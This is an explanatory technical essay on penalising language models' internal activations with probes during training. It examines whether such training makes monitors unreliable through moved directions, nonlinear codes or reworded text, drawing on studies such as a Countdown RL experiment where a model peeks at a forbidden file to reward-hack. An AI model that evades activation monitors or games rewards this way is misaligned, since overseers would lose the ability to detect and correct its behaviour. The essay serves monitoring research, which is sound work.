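# How the training stage of an internal-state penalty affects the risk of obfuscation

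## Internal-state penalties and the stages at which they can be applied

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes these probabilities through many layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. An internal-state penalty is a term in the training objective that a developer computes from those numbers, not only from the finished text. If a certain pattern in the numbers correlates with lying, the developer can penalize that pattern so that training reduces it.

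Penalizing a model's internal states is appealing because its finished text can mislead. Libon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* that a capable model may satisfy an output-based objective by faking compliance, and that faking could be harder when the objective targets the model's internals. But safety researchers hope to use those same internals to catch a misbehaving model, and training against them may ruin them for that purpose. Some people in the field call the practice "the most forbidden technique". Whether it deserves the name depends partly on when in training the penalty is applied.

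### Activations, probes and their scores

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one input. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that detects a concept from an activation. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) built a toxicity probe by having Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, respond to toxic comments. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and used a separate text classifier to label each response toxic or not. They then used logistic regression on 500 of these samples to find the weights that best separated the two groups. They trained probes at the model's 34 layers and kept the one at layer 20, which did best on validation data.

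Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Say the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the probe's weights are (0.8, −0.5, 0.4) and its offset is −1. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and adds the offset, which gives 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.3. The logistic function turns this score into a probability of 0.79 that the concept is present. An activation of (0.5, 1, 0) would score −1.1, which gives a probability of 0.25.

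For example, three deceptive texts might score 1.3, 0.4 and −0.6, and three honest ones −0.2, −1.1 and −1.5. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags two of the three deceptive texts (a true positive rate of 67%) and no honest ones (a false positive rate of 0%). With a threshold of −1, it flags all three deceptive texts but also one honest one. AUC describes the ranking without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random deceptive text scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Here the deceptive text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

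AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it can miss a loss of detection at a fixed threshold. If training lowers all six scores by 2, the ranking is the same and the AUC is still 0.89, but with the alarm threshold left at 0, the probe now catches nothing.

Many of these methods also use a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually its own starting point. The KL divergence is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each possible token's new probability divided by its old one. If the reference model gives "yes" and "no" half each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Because the penalty depends only on outputs, a model can rearrange its activations without increasing it as long as its output probabilities stay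 the same.

### What each stage optimises

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training pipeline of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes it a convenient guide to the stages of training.

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the data, which for Olmo 3 was up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other material. The model predicts each next token, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0. Olmo 3 then went through 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining") and a shorter stage on long documents.

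After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of requests with good responses. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same as in pretraining. The data is different, and the loss now counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to answer requests rather than predict them.

Preference training uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In direct preference optimisation (DPO) the loss for a preferred response A and a rejected response B is

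−log σ( β × [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

where π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to A, π₀(A) is the probability from a frozen reference copy, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how tightly the formula ties the model to the reference. The loss falls when the model raises A, relative to the reference, by more than it raises B.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them. The grader may be a learned reward model or a program that checks the answer to a maths problem. Policy-gradient methods use the grader's score only as a number, so they don't need the grader's derivative. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's reward R times its probability π. Since the derivative of π is π times the derivative of log π, the derivative of the expected reward is the average, over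 sampled responses, of R times the derivative of log π. Training therefore samples some responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt and replaces each reward with its difference from the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used GRPO on a small Olmo 2 model, with 16 responses per prompt and a light KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty.

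Inference-time steering changes a model's activations without training it. The developer picks a direction in activation space, such as the average difference between activations on honest and dishonest text, and adds a multiple of it at some layer while the model generates text. The weights don't change, so the model returns to its original behavior when the developer stops adding the vector.

### Where the penalty enters

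Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, put the training-time methods into one formula:

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ · ω(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, R is the task loss for the current training stage, ω ≥ 0 measures a violation in the activations, and λ sets how strongly that violation is penalized. Many different models reach the same task loss, which is the reason to add ω. For example, a coding model can pass its tests by solving the problem or by reading the tests, and R alone doesn't separate the two. A finite λ discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

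Fel and colleagues distinguish penalties on expression from penalties on reliance. An expression penalty penalizes the presence of the concept by running a probe on each token and summing the per-token penalties. A reliance penalty instead targets the concept's influence on the answer. For example, a model that screens résumés may well encode the applicant's gender, and the simplest reliance penalty is the squared slope of the model's verdict along the gender direction. If moving along that direction doesn't change the verdict, the penalty is zero, even though a probe might still detect gender accurately.

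The formula can be used unchanged in supervised fine-tuning. Wehner and Fritz trained on toxic comments with the usual loss plus λ times the toxicity probability from a frozen probe, and settled on λ = 1. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned without any example responses for the target behaviour. Their model writes its own responses, a probe scores every token, and the loss is max(0, 1 + score), which is zero when the score is −1 or lower. A KL term keeps the model close to its old behaviour on harmless requests. The formula would also work in pretraining, but a newly initialised network has no learned concepts to probe, so a developer would have to wait for them to form and probably refit the probe as they change.

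In DPO, an internal-state penalty can be applied through the preference labels or through the loss. Wehner and Fritz sampled five responses to each prompt and labelled the one with the lowest probe score "preferred" and the one with the highest "rejected". They left the DPO loss unchanged, so their method has no λ. Fel and colleagues kept the existing preference pairs and added a reliance penalty to the loss, to stop Olmo 3 from becoming more sycophantic during DPO.

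In RL, the developer subtracts the probe's score, weighted by λ, from the reward. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to one of the two correct responses above and 0 to the other three responses. With λ = 1, the rewards become 0.2, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.3. The flagged response drops from above average to below average, so GRPO will make it less likely even though its answer was correct.

Steering has no penalty term, because nothing is being minimised while the model runs.

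### What differs between the stages

Comparing a penalty in fine-tuning with a penalty in RL combines several differences, at least four of which could matter for obfuscation. The table shows the usual setup. The pretraining learning rate is the peak rate that Ettinger and colleagues used for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and the other rates come from *WildTrace* (2026), which repeated the later training stages on that model.

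| Stage | Learning rate | Do gradients reach the probe? | Text in training | Training still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes | Fixed corpus | Every later stage |
| SFT | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes | Usually fixed examples | DPO and RL |
| DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Only if the penalty is in the loss | Fixed pairs | RL |
| RL | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Usually not | The model's own | Little or none |
| Steering | None | No | The model's own | None |

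The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and the number of steps together limit how far the weights can still move. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that all of Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of pretraining. A late penalty therefore acts on a model whose representations have mostly settled. This conclusion has limits, though, because post-training can still be substantial. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base model and 9 on post-training, then ran RL for 21 more days, on fewer chips, to get a better version. Lambert describes RL compute as growing rapidly across the industry.

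A probe's score is attached if the developer differentiates through it, so that gradients reach the probe, and detached if it is used only as a number. The training stage doesn't determine which kind is used. Fel and colleagues, for example, ran RL with both. When the model trains on fixed text, adding a detached score to the loss has no effect because the score is a constant. A detached score can then affect training only if the developer uses it to select or weight the training data, such as by choosing preference pairs.

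The ways a probe's score can fall depend on whether the model writes the text. In pretraining, the model receives the true next token at every step, whatever it predicted, a procedure known as teacher forcing (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Because the text is fixed, the score can fall only if the model's activations on that text change. A model that writes its own text can also get a lower score by writing something else, which may be a real improvement or the same misbehaviour in wording that the probe misses.

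A penalty applied in pretraining is followed by several more training stages, any of which might undo its effect or shift the representations again. Wehner and Fritz took their measurements from the penalised run itself, as did Libon and colleagues. Their results describe the model at that point, but an auditor needs to know about the model that is released.

### Goodhart's law and the auditor's signal

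The general worry goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version, which Lambert quotes, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In Goodhart's case, the model improves on the measure even for new prompts, but the measure doesn't quite match the goal.

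A probe is very vulnerable to obfuscation. It detects a direction that correlated with deception in one model's activations at one point in time, and that correlation is not guaranteed to last. Training that lowers the probe's score may reduce deception, or it may only break the correlation. When Libon and colleagues trained against a fixed probe, the activations quickly moved to the side of its boundary classified as safe, while the unwanted behaviour continued. The probe then no longer provides a useful training signal, and the developer can't use it to detect the failure.

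This is why some people want a detector that is never used in training. It would work like a test set, which researchers keep out of training so that a good result on it is informative. One commenter on Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) explained why internals in particular should be held back. If developers train on behaviour, auditors can still look upstream at the model's written reasoning, and further upstream at its activations. If developers train on the activations and the bad behaviour is no longer visible, the obvious possibility is that the activations now hide it, and auditors have nothing further upstream to check. The commenter also worried that labs will tend to assume a useful method causes no obfuscation until somebody shows that it does.

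Nanda, an interpretability researcher, takes the concern seriously but doesn't think it justifies a taboo. All training applies pressure to some proxy for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He also doubts that the test set is very useful yet, since he knows of no lie detector he would trust. In reply to the commenter, he added that "internals" covers many tools. Nonlinear probes might still work if linear ones break, and a probe for one concept might fail while others keep working. He expected that outside researchers could easily show obfuscation where it happens, but thought they would also have to show either that the method doesn't achieve its purpose or that the tool it breaks was useful.

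## What obfuscation is and how it is told apart from real change

To show that a penalty caused obfuscation, researchers have to check separately whether the unwanted behaviour stopped and whether the monitor can still detect the concept. They can't determine either from a falling probe score alone.

An auditor has to check the behaviour without using the probe, for example by having a person or another model grade the answers. The auditor also has to test the probe on fixed examples. This can be done by running texts that already have labels, such as deceptive or honest, through the trained model and computing the probe's AUC on the new activations. Because the texts haven't changed, any drop in AUC comes from changes in the activations.

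| | Monitor still detects the concept | Monitor no longer detects the concept |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour stopped** | Real improvement | Real improvement, but auditors lose a tool |
| **Behaviour continues** | The penalty failed, and auditors can see that it failed | Obfuscation |

Training can improve a model's behavior while making its monitor unreliable. In an RL experiment by Fel and colleagues, training through a probe stopped a model from cheating but left the original probe only slightly better than guessing at detecting cheating in fixed transcripts. This isn't obfuscation, because the model no longer cheats. But if the cheating came back after more training, the old probe would probably miss it.

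Fel and colleagues prefer the word "circumvention" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, without any intent. Either word can be used without implying that the model is trying to hide something.

### Changed text, changed activations and ordinary drift

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives an odd example of a model lowering its probe score by writing different text. Libon and colleagues took a Llama model without its refusal behaviour, trained it against harmfulness probes, and asked it for a tutorial on making a bomb. The model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This counts as an improvement because the harm is gone. It would have been text-level evasion if the model had given real bomb-making instructions in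 wording that the probe doesn't flag.

Representation-level evasion changes the model's activations without changing its text. A frozen reader, meaning an unchanged copy of the starting model, helps to distinguish this from evasion through wording. Suppose the trained model writes a harmful answer and the old probe gives it a low score. The auditor can feed the same answer to the frozen copy and run the probe there. If the probe flags the answer on the copy's activations, the trained model's activations have changed. If the probe misses it on both models, the wording is enough to get past the probe. Both kinds of evasion can occur in the same run.

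Activations also change in training without a penalty. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after routine updates to the models. The probes covered harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that look similar. Varying the layer, update and training sample as well gave 2,520 combinations.

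Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was quantized first, even though nothing in this training rewarded a lower probe score. About one in seven of the fine-tuned cases ended below an AUC of 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable.

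The information had mostly survived. In 42 cases, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired old probes without using labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This worked for all 111 stale probes in the test.

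Probes for private information dropped by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases, but refusal probes did so in only 8%, even though some of the fine-tuning trained refusal directly. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that refusal fine-tuning harmed ordinary probes far more than quantization alone did. But it reported clear losses on XSTest, the prompt set Duan used for the refusal probes, so those probes may be less stable with other models or training data.

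A study of an internal-state penalty therefore needs a control run with the same training but no penalty. Suppose the old probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 with the penalty and to 0.88 without it. Ordinary drift then explains about half of the drop, which the penalised run alone would not show.

### Expressing a concept and relying on it

A penalty can target what a model expresses or what it relies on, and this determines what counts as the behaviour stopping. A grader can usually check for expression, such as harmful instructions, by reading the output, but reliance is harder to check. Fel and colleagues point out that an outside judge who sees that a résumé mentions gender still can't see whether the screening model's score depends on it.

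To find out, someone has to change the gender and see whether the score changes. Fel and colleagues do this inside the model, for example by deleting the gender coordinate from the activation or replacing it with another applicant's. The test is valid only if the change affects gender alone.

They also did this from the outside for image classifiers, by covering parts of the picture. They trained one chainsaw classifier to rely on the saw and another to rely on the wood nearby. Covering the wood lowered the wood classifier's score by about 75%, while covering the saw barely changed it. Covering the saw lowered the saw classifier's score by about 63%.

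A model can rely on a concept without expressing it. To refuse a harmful request, for example, it has to rely on recognising harm without expressing any in its answer. A résumé screener can also encode gender without using it, so whether a probe still detects gender after training doesn't establish whether the training worked. The best outcome is a concept that auditors can still read but that doesn't affect the answer.

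A reliance penalty also needs the right direction, and even an accurate probe can give the wrong one. Suppose gender shifts an activation by (1, 1), and other differences between applicants add independent noise with a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The best linear probe puts more weight on the less noisy coordinate by dividing each shift by its variance, which gives (¼, 1), or (1, 4) after scaling.

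A screener that scores applicants as 4 times the first coordinate minus the second has a slope of 4 × 1 − 1 × 4 = 0 along the probe's direction, so the penalty is zero. But changing an applicant's gender moves the activation by (1, 1), which still changes the score by 4 − 1 = 3. For this reason Fel and colleagues mostly penalise the slope along the difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In this example, that difference is (1, 1).

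### Where a concept can go

Fel and colleagues find that when a penalty or an edit acts on a concept's direction, the concept can move to another direction in the same layer, disappear from the layer, or remain encoded nonlinearly.

Information moves out of a penalized direction because it is still useful for the task. If the background of a photo helps to classify the bird, and the penalty covers only one direction, training can lower the task loss by encoding the background in a different direction, where a new linear probe finds it. In a mathematical model of this process, the new copy grows along directions that the later layers already use for legitimate features, which makes it harder to remove without hurting task performance.

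If the concept disappears from the layer, later layers that depend only on that layer can't use it. The behaviour really changes, but the auditor can no longer read the concept from that layer.

The nonlinear code is less intuitive, and four activations with two coordinates each are enough to show it.

| Activation (x, y) | Concept present? | x × y | ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
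| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | No | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | No | −1 | 0 |

Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. For any linear probe, the scores of the two positive points add up to twice the probe's offset, and so do the scores of the two negative points. No linear probe can therefore put both positives above a threshold and both negatives below it, and every linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5. The product of the coordinates separates the groups perfectly.

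The last column shows that two ReLU units in the next layer are enough to turn the hidden concept back into a number that any linear probe could read. ReLU is a standard neural network operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The concept can therefore still affect the model's behaviour even though every linear probe at the earlier layer misses it.

Networks get such a code almost for free. Take one ReLU unit that receives a + b, where a is a legitimate feature and b is the unwanted concept. The part of its output that changes sign with b is half of b + m, where

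m = ½(|a + b| − |a − b|) = ab / max(|a|, |b|)

Linearly removing the concept deletes b and leaves m, which has the same sign as the product ab. If a is 3, then m is 1 when b is 1 and −1 when b is −1. If a is −3, the signs flip. Across both values of a, m is uncorrelated with b. But a later layer can correct for the flip if it also receives a, so the pair (a, m) carries the concept in the same way as the four points above.

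Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network with six legitimate inputs and one unwanted input, using five random seeds. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the unwanted input and 60.8% without it. They trained the network normally, then removed the unwanted input's direction at a middle layer and kept training.

When they kept removing the same direction, the network rebuilt the input in another direction, and within 100 steps a linear probe could predict the input perfectly. Removing the new direction as well lowered accuracy to 42–56% during the first 1,000 steps, worse than a network that never had the input, because the legitimate features now shared that direction.

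When they instead recomputed the direction every 20 steps, the network at first rebuilt the input linearly between updates. After several hundred steps it shifted to the nonlinear code. By the end, accuracy right after a fresh removal was about 79%, so the removal had stopped working. A small nonlinear probe explained at least 95% of the variation in the unwanted input, while a linear probe explained at most 27%. The timing depends on the setup. In another version, run with a single seed, the nonlinear code took over only when they updated the direction at least every 10 steps.

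In one control experiment, an untrained network already contained the code, so training only strengthened it and taught the layer above to use it. In another, Fel and colleagues took out the nonlinear block above the removal, and the network couldn't use the code, so its accuracy fell to 50%.

### Five levels of monitoring

"The concept is still monitorable" can mean two very different things: that the old probe works, or that some new detector does. Fel and colleagues define five levels by how much of the original linear probe the auditor has to replace.

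| Level | What the auditor uses | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The old probe, unchanged | The old direction no longer works. The concept may have moved or gone. |
| L2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is no longer linearly readable at this layer. |
| L3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | This type of probe can't find the concept here, which suggests erasure. |
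| L4 | A probe at another layer | The concept isn't readable at the layers the auditor tried. |
| L5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The text doesn't reveal the concept to that model. |

The lowest level that works helps identify what happened. If L1 fails and L2 works, the concept has moved. If L2 fails and L3 works, the concept is encoded nonlinearly, and a probe after the next nonlinear layer may well find it in linear form. If L1, L2 and L3 all fail, the concept is probably no longer in the layer. Unlike the other levels, L5 doesn't look inside the trained model, so success there doesn't show whether the model's own activations are readable.

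A failure at L3 is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) modified representations so that one nonlinear classifier could no longer predict a concept from them, but other nonlinear classifiers still could. An auditor who tries one small network and finds nothing has therefore learned little about whether a different network would find the concept.

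Even after a success at L3, the auditor still has to measure the behaviour, because a flexible probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In the small network without its upper block, a nonlinear probe could still read the unwanted input even though the network's output could not usefully depend on it.

The levels also can't separate evasion from ordinary drift. Duan's stale probes failed at L1 and mostly recovered at L2, but a concept that moved to escape a penalty would produce the same pattern, so only the control run can distinguish the two.

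L1 matters most for everyday monitoring because L2, L3 and L4 need labelled examples and someone who decides to retrain the probe. A company that trains a probe once and leaves it running has only L1, and there may be no warning when L1 fails.

### The Waterbirds experiments

Fel and colleagues found their clearest evidence for all three mechanisms in image models, where they could control both the concept and the task. They made a version of Waterbirds, a benchmark that combines pictures of birds with backgrounds of land or water. In all 2,066 training images, landbirds appeared on land and waterbirds on water, so a classifier could label every image correctly using only the background.

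The test set showed 256 new birds on both backgrounds. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The experiments started from DINOv2, a pretrained image model. The background direction was estimated from 64 birds, each on both backgrounds. Most results are averages over three seeds.

In the first experiments, DINOv2 was frozen and only the classifier on top was trained. All seven reliance penalties brought worst-group accuracy above 94%, and the old background probe worked as well as before because the activations it reads had not changed. Three methods that edit the activations to remove the background reached similar accuracy but left the old probe near chance. The choice of direction mattered here. Penalising the difference-of-means direction gave about 90%, compared with about 80% for the direction of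 a logistic probe fitted to the same images.

One direction may not be enough for a messier concept. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, a common treatment for the condition, and nobody else did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for training on balanced data. The researchers had a language model pick out suspicious visual features and penalised up to eight directions built from them. This worked better than penalising a single direction, and in several cases it matched or beat balanced training. Drains vary in side and position, and other cues such as image borders may also have served as shortcuts. The test had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

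The results changed when Fel and colleagues let all of DINOv2 train. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, while penalties at the last layer reached between 93% and 97.7% when the researchers recomputed the background direction every 100 steps. Accuracy also rose when they kept the direction fixed, but the classifier had stopped using that direction while the rest of the model encoded the background information elsewhere.

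When the direction was updated every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% and stayed there. When it was updated every 5,000 steps, the classifier came to rely on the background again between updates, and accuracy dropped for a while after each update. The right interval depends on how fast the model re-encodes the concept, which depends partly on the learning rate.

Whether the background stayed readable depended on the form of the penalty. The gradient penalty is the square of the slope from the résumé example, taken here along the background direction. The gradient-times-input penalty multiplies this slope by the activation's coordinate along that direction before squaring. If the slope is 0.5 and the coordinate is 2, the gradient penalty is 0.5² = 0.25 and the gradient-times-input penalty is (0.5 × 2)² = 1.

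The gradient and gradient-times-input penalties are both zero when the slope is zero, which means that the classifier ignores the background. But gradient-times-input is also zero when the coordinate is zero, which can happen if the model stops encoding the background during training. Fel and colleagues prove that all their penalties favour the same solutions when a linear classifier is trained on fixed activations. When DINOv2 was trainable, however, the old probe kept an AUC near 1 under the gradient penalty but fell close to guessing under gradient-times-input.

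The second result, which Fel and colleagues describe as erasure, was only partial erasure. The AUC of new probes, both linear and nonlinear, fell from 0.98 to 0.84, a large loss but still far better than guessing. The nonlinear probe was never more than 0.02 better than the linear one, so there is no sign of a hidden nonlinear code. The result also depended on the model, since the same penalty left the background linearly readable throughout in ResNet-50, an older type of image network.

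Fel and colleagues prevented this kind of erasure by blocking the gradient through the coordinate, so that training could lower the penalty only through the slope. The background then remained as readable as in ordinary training. As they let more of that gradient through, the old probe's AUC dropped abruptly at a critical point, which came sooner for stronger penalties.

**LEACE at block 9.** The nonlinear code appeared when they intervened at block 9, an intermediate layer, while the whole model was still training. Their own penalties did well, with worst-group accuracies between 85.9% and 93.8% and an AUC of at least 0.98 for the old probe. They compared these penalties with LEACE, a method that makes the smallest edit to activations that gives the land and water images the same average activation.

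After LEACE, the old probe had an AUC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe at the same layer scored above 0.98. Within two more layers, both linear probes worked again. LEACE had made the two groups' averages equal, but the groups were still spread out in different directions, much like the four points in the table. An auditor with only linear probes at block 9 would have concluded that the background was gone, even though later layers could still recover it.

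This is the best evidence so far that a trained model can retain a concept that linear monitors miss in this way, and it comes from an erasure method in an image classifier. Fel and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models trained against harmfulness probes. Nonlinear probes outperformed new linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, about the same margin as in runs without the penalty.

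## Why it matters whether gradients pass through the monitor

Training can lower a model's average probe score by making high-scoring responses rarer, or by changing the activations so that the same responses score lower. The gradient of the penalty has a term for each. Detaching the score removes the second term, which directly rewards moving activations away from the probe.

### The two terms of the gradient

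Suppose a model writes a response τ with probability π(τ), and a probe on the model's own activations gives that response a score s(τ). Both depend on the weights. The expected penalty is the sum of π(τ) × s(τ) over all possible responses, and the product rule splits its gradient in two:

∇ Σ π(τ) s(τ) = Σ s(τ) ∇π(τ) + Σ π(τ) ∇s(τ)

Rewriting ∇π as for the expected reward in RL turns both sums into averages (written E) over responses that the model samples:

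gradient = E[ s(τ) ∇log π(τ) ] + E[ ∇s(τ) ]

The first part, the text term, changes which texts the model writes. The second part, the activation term, changes the score of a fixed text by changing the model's activations on that text.

This is a special case of a general result by Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. They point out that the first kind of term needs only the value of the cost, so it works even if the cost jumps or the samples are discrete, as tokens are. The second kind needs the cost's derivative but is usually less noisy, because the first relies on comparing samples.

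For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses. Response A scores 0.9, response B scores 0.1, and the model writes each half the time. Raising A's logit (the number that the model turns into a probability) by a small amount raises A's probability by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times that amount. Each unit of probability that moves from B to A adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the expected penalty. The text term's derivative is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 with respect to A's logit and −0.2 with respect to B's. A training step with a learning rate of 1 lowers A's logit by 0.2 and raises B's by 0.2, after which the model writes A about 40% of the time. If both responses had scored 0.9, the derivative would have been zero, because moving probability between them would not have changed the expected penalty.

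The activation term can lower the penalty without changing how often the model writes A. A linear probe's raw score is about 2.2 at a probability of 0.9 and about −2.2 at 0.1. If the probe's weight vector has length 1, moving A's activation 4.4 units opposite to that vector lowers the probe's probability for A to 0.1 as well. The expected penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the model still writes A half the time. The activation term also lowers the penalty when the probe gives every response 0.9, because it doesn't depend on comparing responses.

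### The same outputs from different activations

A model's activations can change a lot while its outputs stay the same. Suppose a layer produces the activation (3, 1) and the next layer multiplies it by the weights (2, 1), which gives an output of 7. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads 3. If we rotate both the activation and the next layer's weights by 90 degrees, they become (−1, 3) and (−1, 2). The output is still 1 + 6 = 7, but the old probe now reads −1. A new probe with weights (0, 1) reads 3 again.

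The same trick works with a nonlinear step in between, because a block's input weights can cancel the rotation before the nonlinearity and its output weights can restore it afterwards (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). In a full transformer, all layers read from and add to one running activation, so the embeddings, every layer and the output head must share the same rotation (*ARO*, 2026). *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that rotating a language model throughout doesn't change its output for any input. Models whose normalisation step subtracts the mean of an activation's entries don't allow every rotation.

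A KL penalty on outputs would be zero for the rotated model, however badly the old probe performs. Ordinary training is unlikely to find such a perfectly coordinated rotation, but it can still change the probe's score with little effect on the outputs by moving an activation along a direction that has little influence on later layers.

### Why the training stage and gradient access go together

In supervised fine-tuning, the text is fixed, so a penalty can have an effect only if gradients pass through the monitor's score. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity penalty worked this way. Reinforcement learning already uses rewards as plain numbers, so a probe's score can be added to the reward without passing gradients through the probe.

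Practical considerations also favor a detached score. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda estimated that a detached score would be "fairly annoying" for a frontier lab to add. The lab would have to run the probe while sampling, or run the model again over each finished response. He expected anything that interacts with backpropagation to be harder. Another commenter thought the changes would take a few days at most.

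Comparing a typical fine-tuning penalty with a typical RL penalty therefore changes gradient access as well as the stage, and a difference in obfuscation could come from either. Several less common setups help to separate the two:

| Setup | Text term | Activation term |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, attached score | No | Yes |
| Model's own text, detached score | Yes | No |
| Model's own text, score in the reward and attached | Yes | Yes |
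| Model's own text, attached loss only | No | Yes |
| Model's own text, frozen reader | Yes | Always zero |

The fourth row shows the method from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Fel and colleagues describe it as keeping both terms, but the loss that Libon and colleagues give only differentiates the scores of responses the model has already written. Nothing in that loss makes a response more likely because it scored low.

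The last row uses an unchanged copy of the starting model, or a separate model, to read the text. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used this kind of reader. The trained model's weights don't affect how the reader scores a given text, so the activation term is zero. A detached score on the trained model's own activations is different, because each weight update changes those activations and therefore the scores at the next step. Libon and colleagues also use the word "frozen", but for a probe that stays fixed while the model it monitors changes, which doesn't protect against changes in the activations.

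### Attached and detached scores in a reward-hacking task

Fel and colleagues compared attached and detached scores within the same RL stage. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle where the model read numbers from a file and combined them to reach a target. A second file contained the target, and the prompt told the model not to open it. A correct answer on the nth attempt earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, which is 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second. The model could earn the full reward by opening the forbidden file ("peeking") or by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in a range stated in the prompt.

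The penalty came from a direction at layer 19 that separates forbidden actions from permitted ones. They took the highest score in each response, compared it with the highest scores of the other 31 responses to the same prompt, and subtracted 0.4 times the standardised result from the reward. They scaled the penalty down when the responses had similar task rewards. Each run lasted 150 updates, and they averaged the results over three seeds for each method.

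Without a penalty, peeking rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty along a random direction made no difference. With a penalty along the real direction, peeking nearly vanished within about ten updates, and the model honestly solved 96–98% of puzzles by the end. This held for detached scores, attached scores, and a frozen reader (a separate model, Qwen3.6-35B). Dropping the responses that peeked worked in only one of three seeds.

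The methods affected the monitor differently. Fel and colleagues ran the trained models on held-out transcripts written by the starting model and measured the monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its detection rates for forbidden and permitted actions. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Probe after training | Attached score | Other variants |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.98 before training) | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 |
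| Refitted | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 |

Balanced accuracy fell by about 0.1 in the variants with a frozen reader. Most of that drop is probably ordinary drift, since nothing in their reward depended on the trained model's activations. In the attached runs, balanced accuracy fell by about 0.3 more. Some of this extra drop may come from a shift in all the scores, since balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, but the probe's direction also moved furthest in these runs. The refitted direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original, compared with 0.65–0.75 for the other policies.

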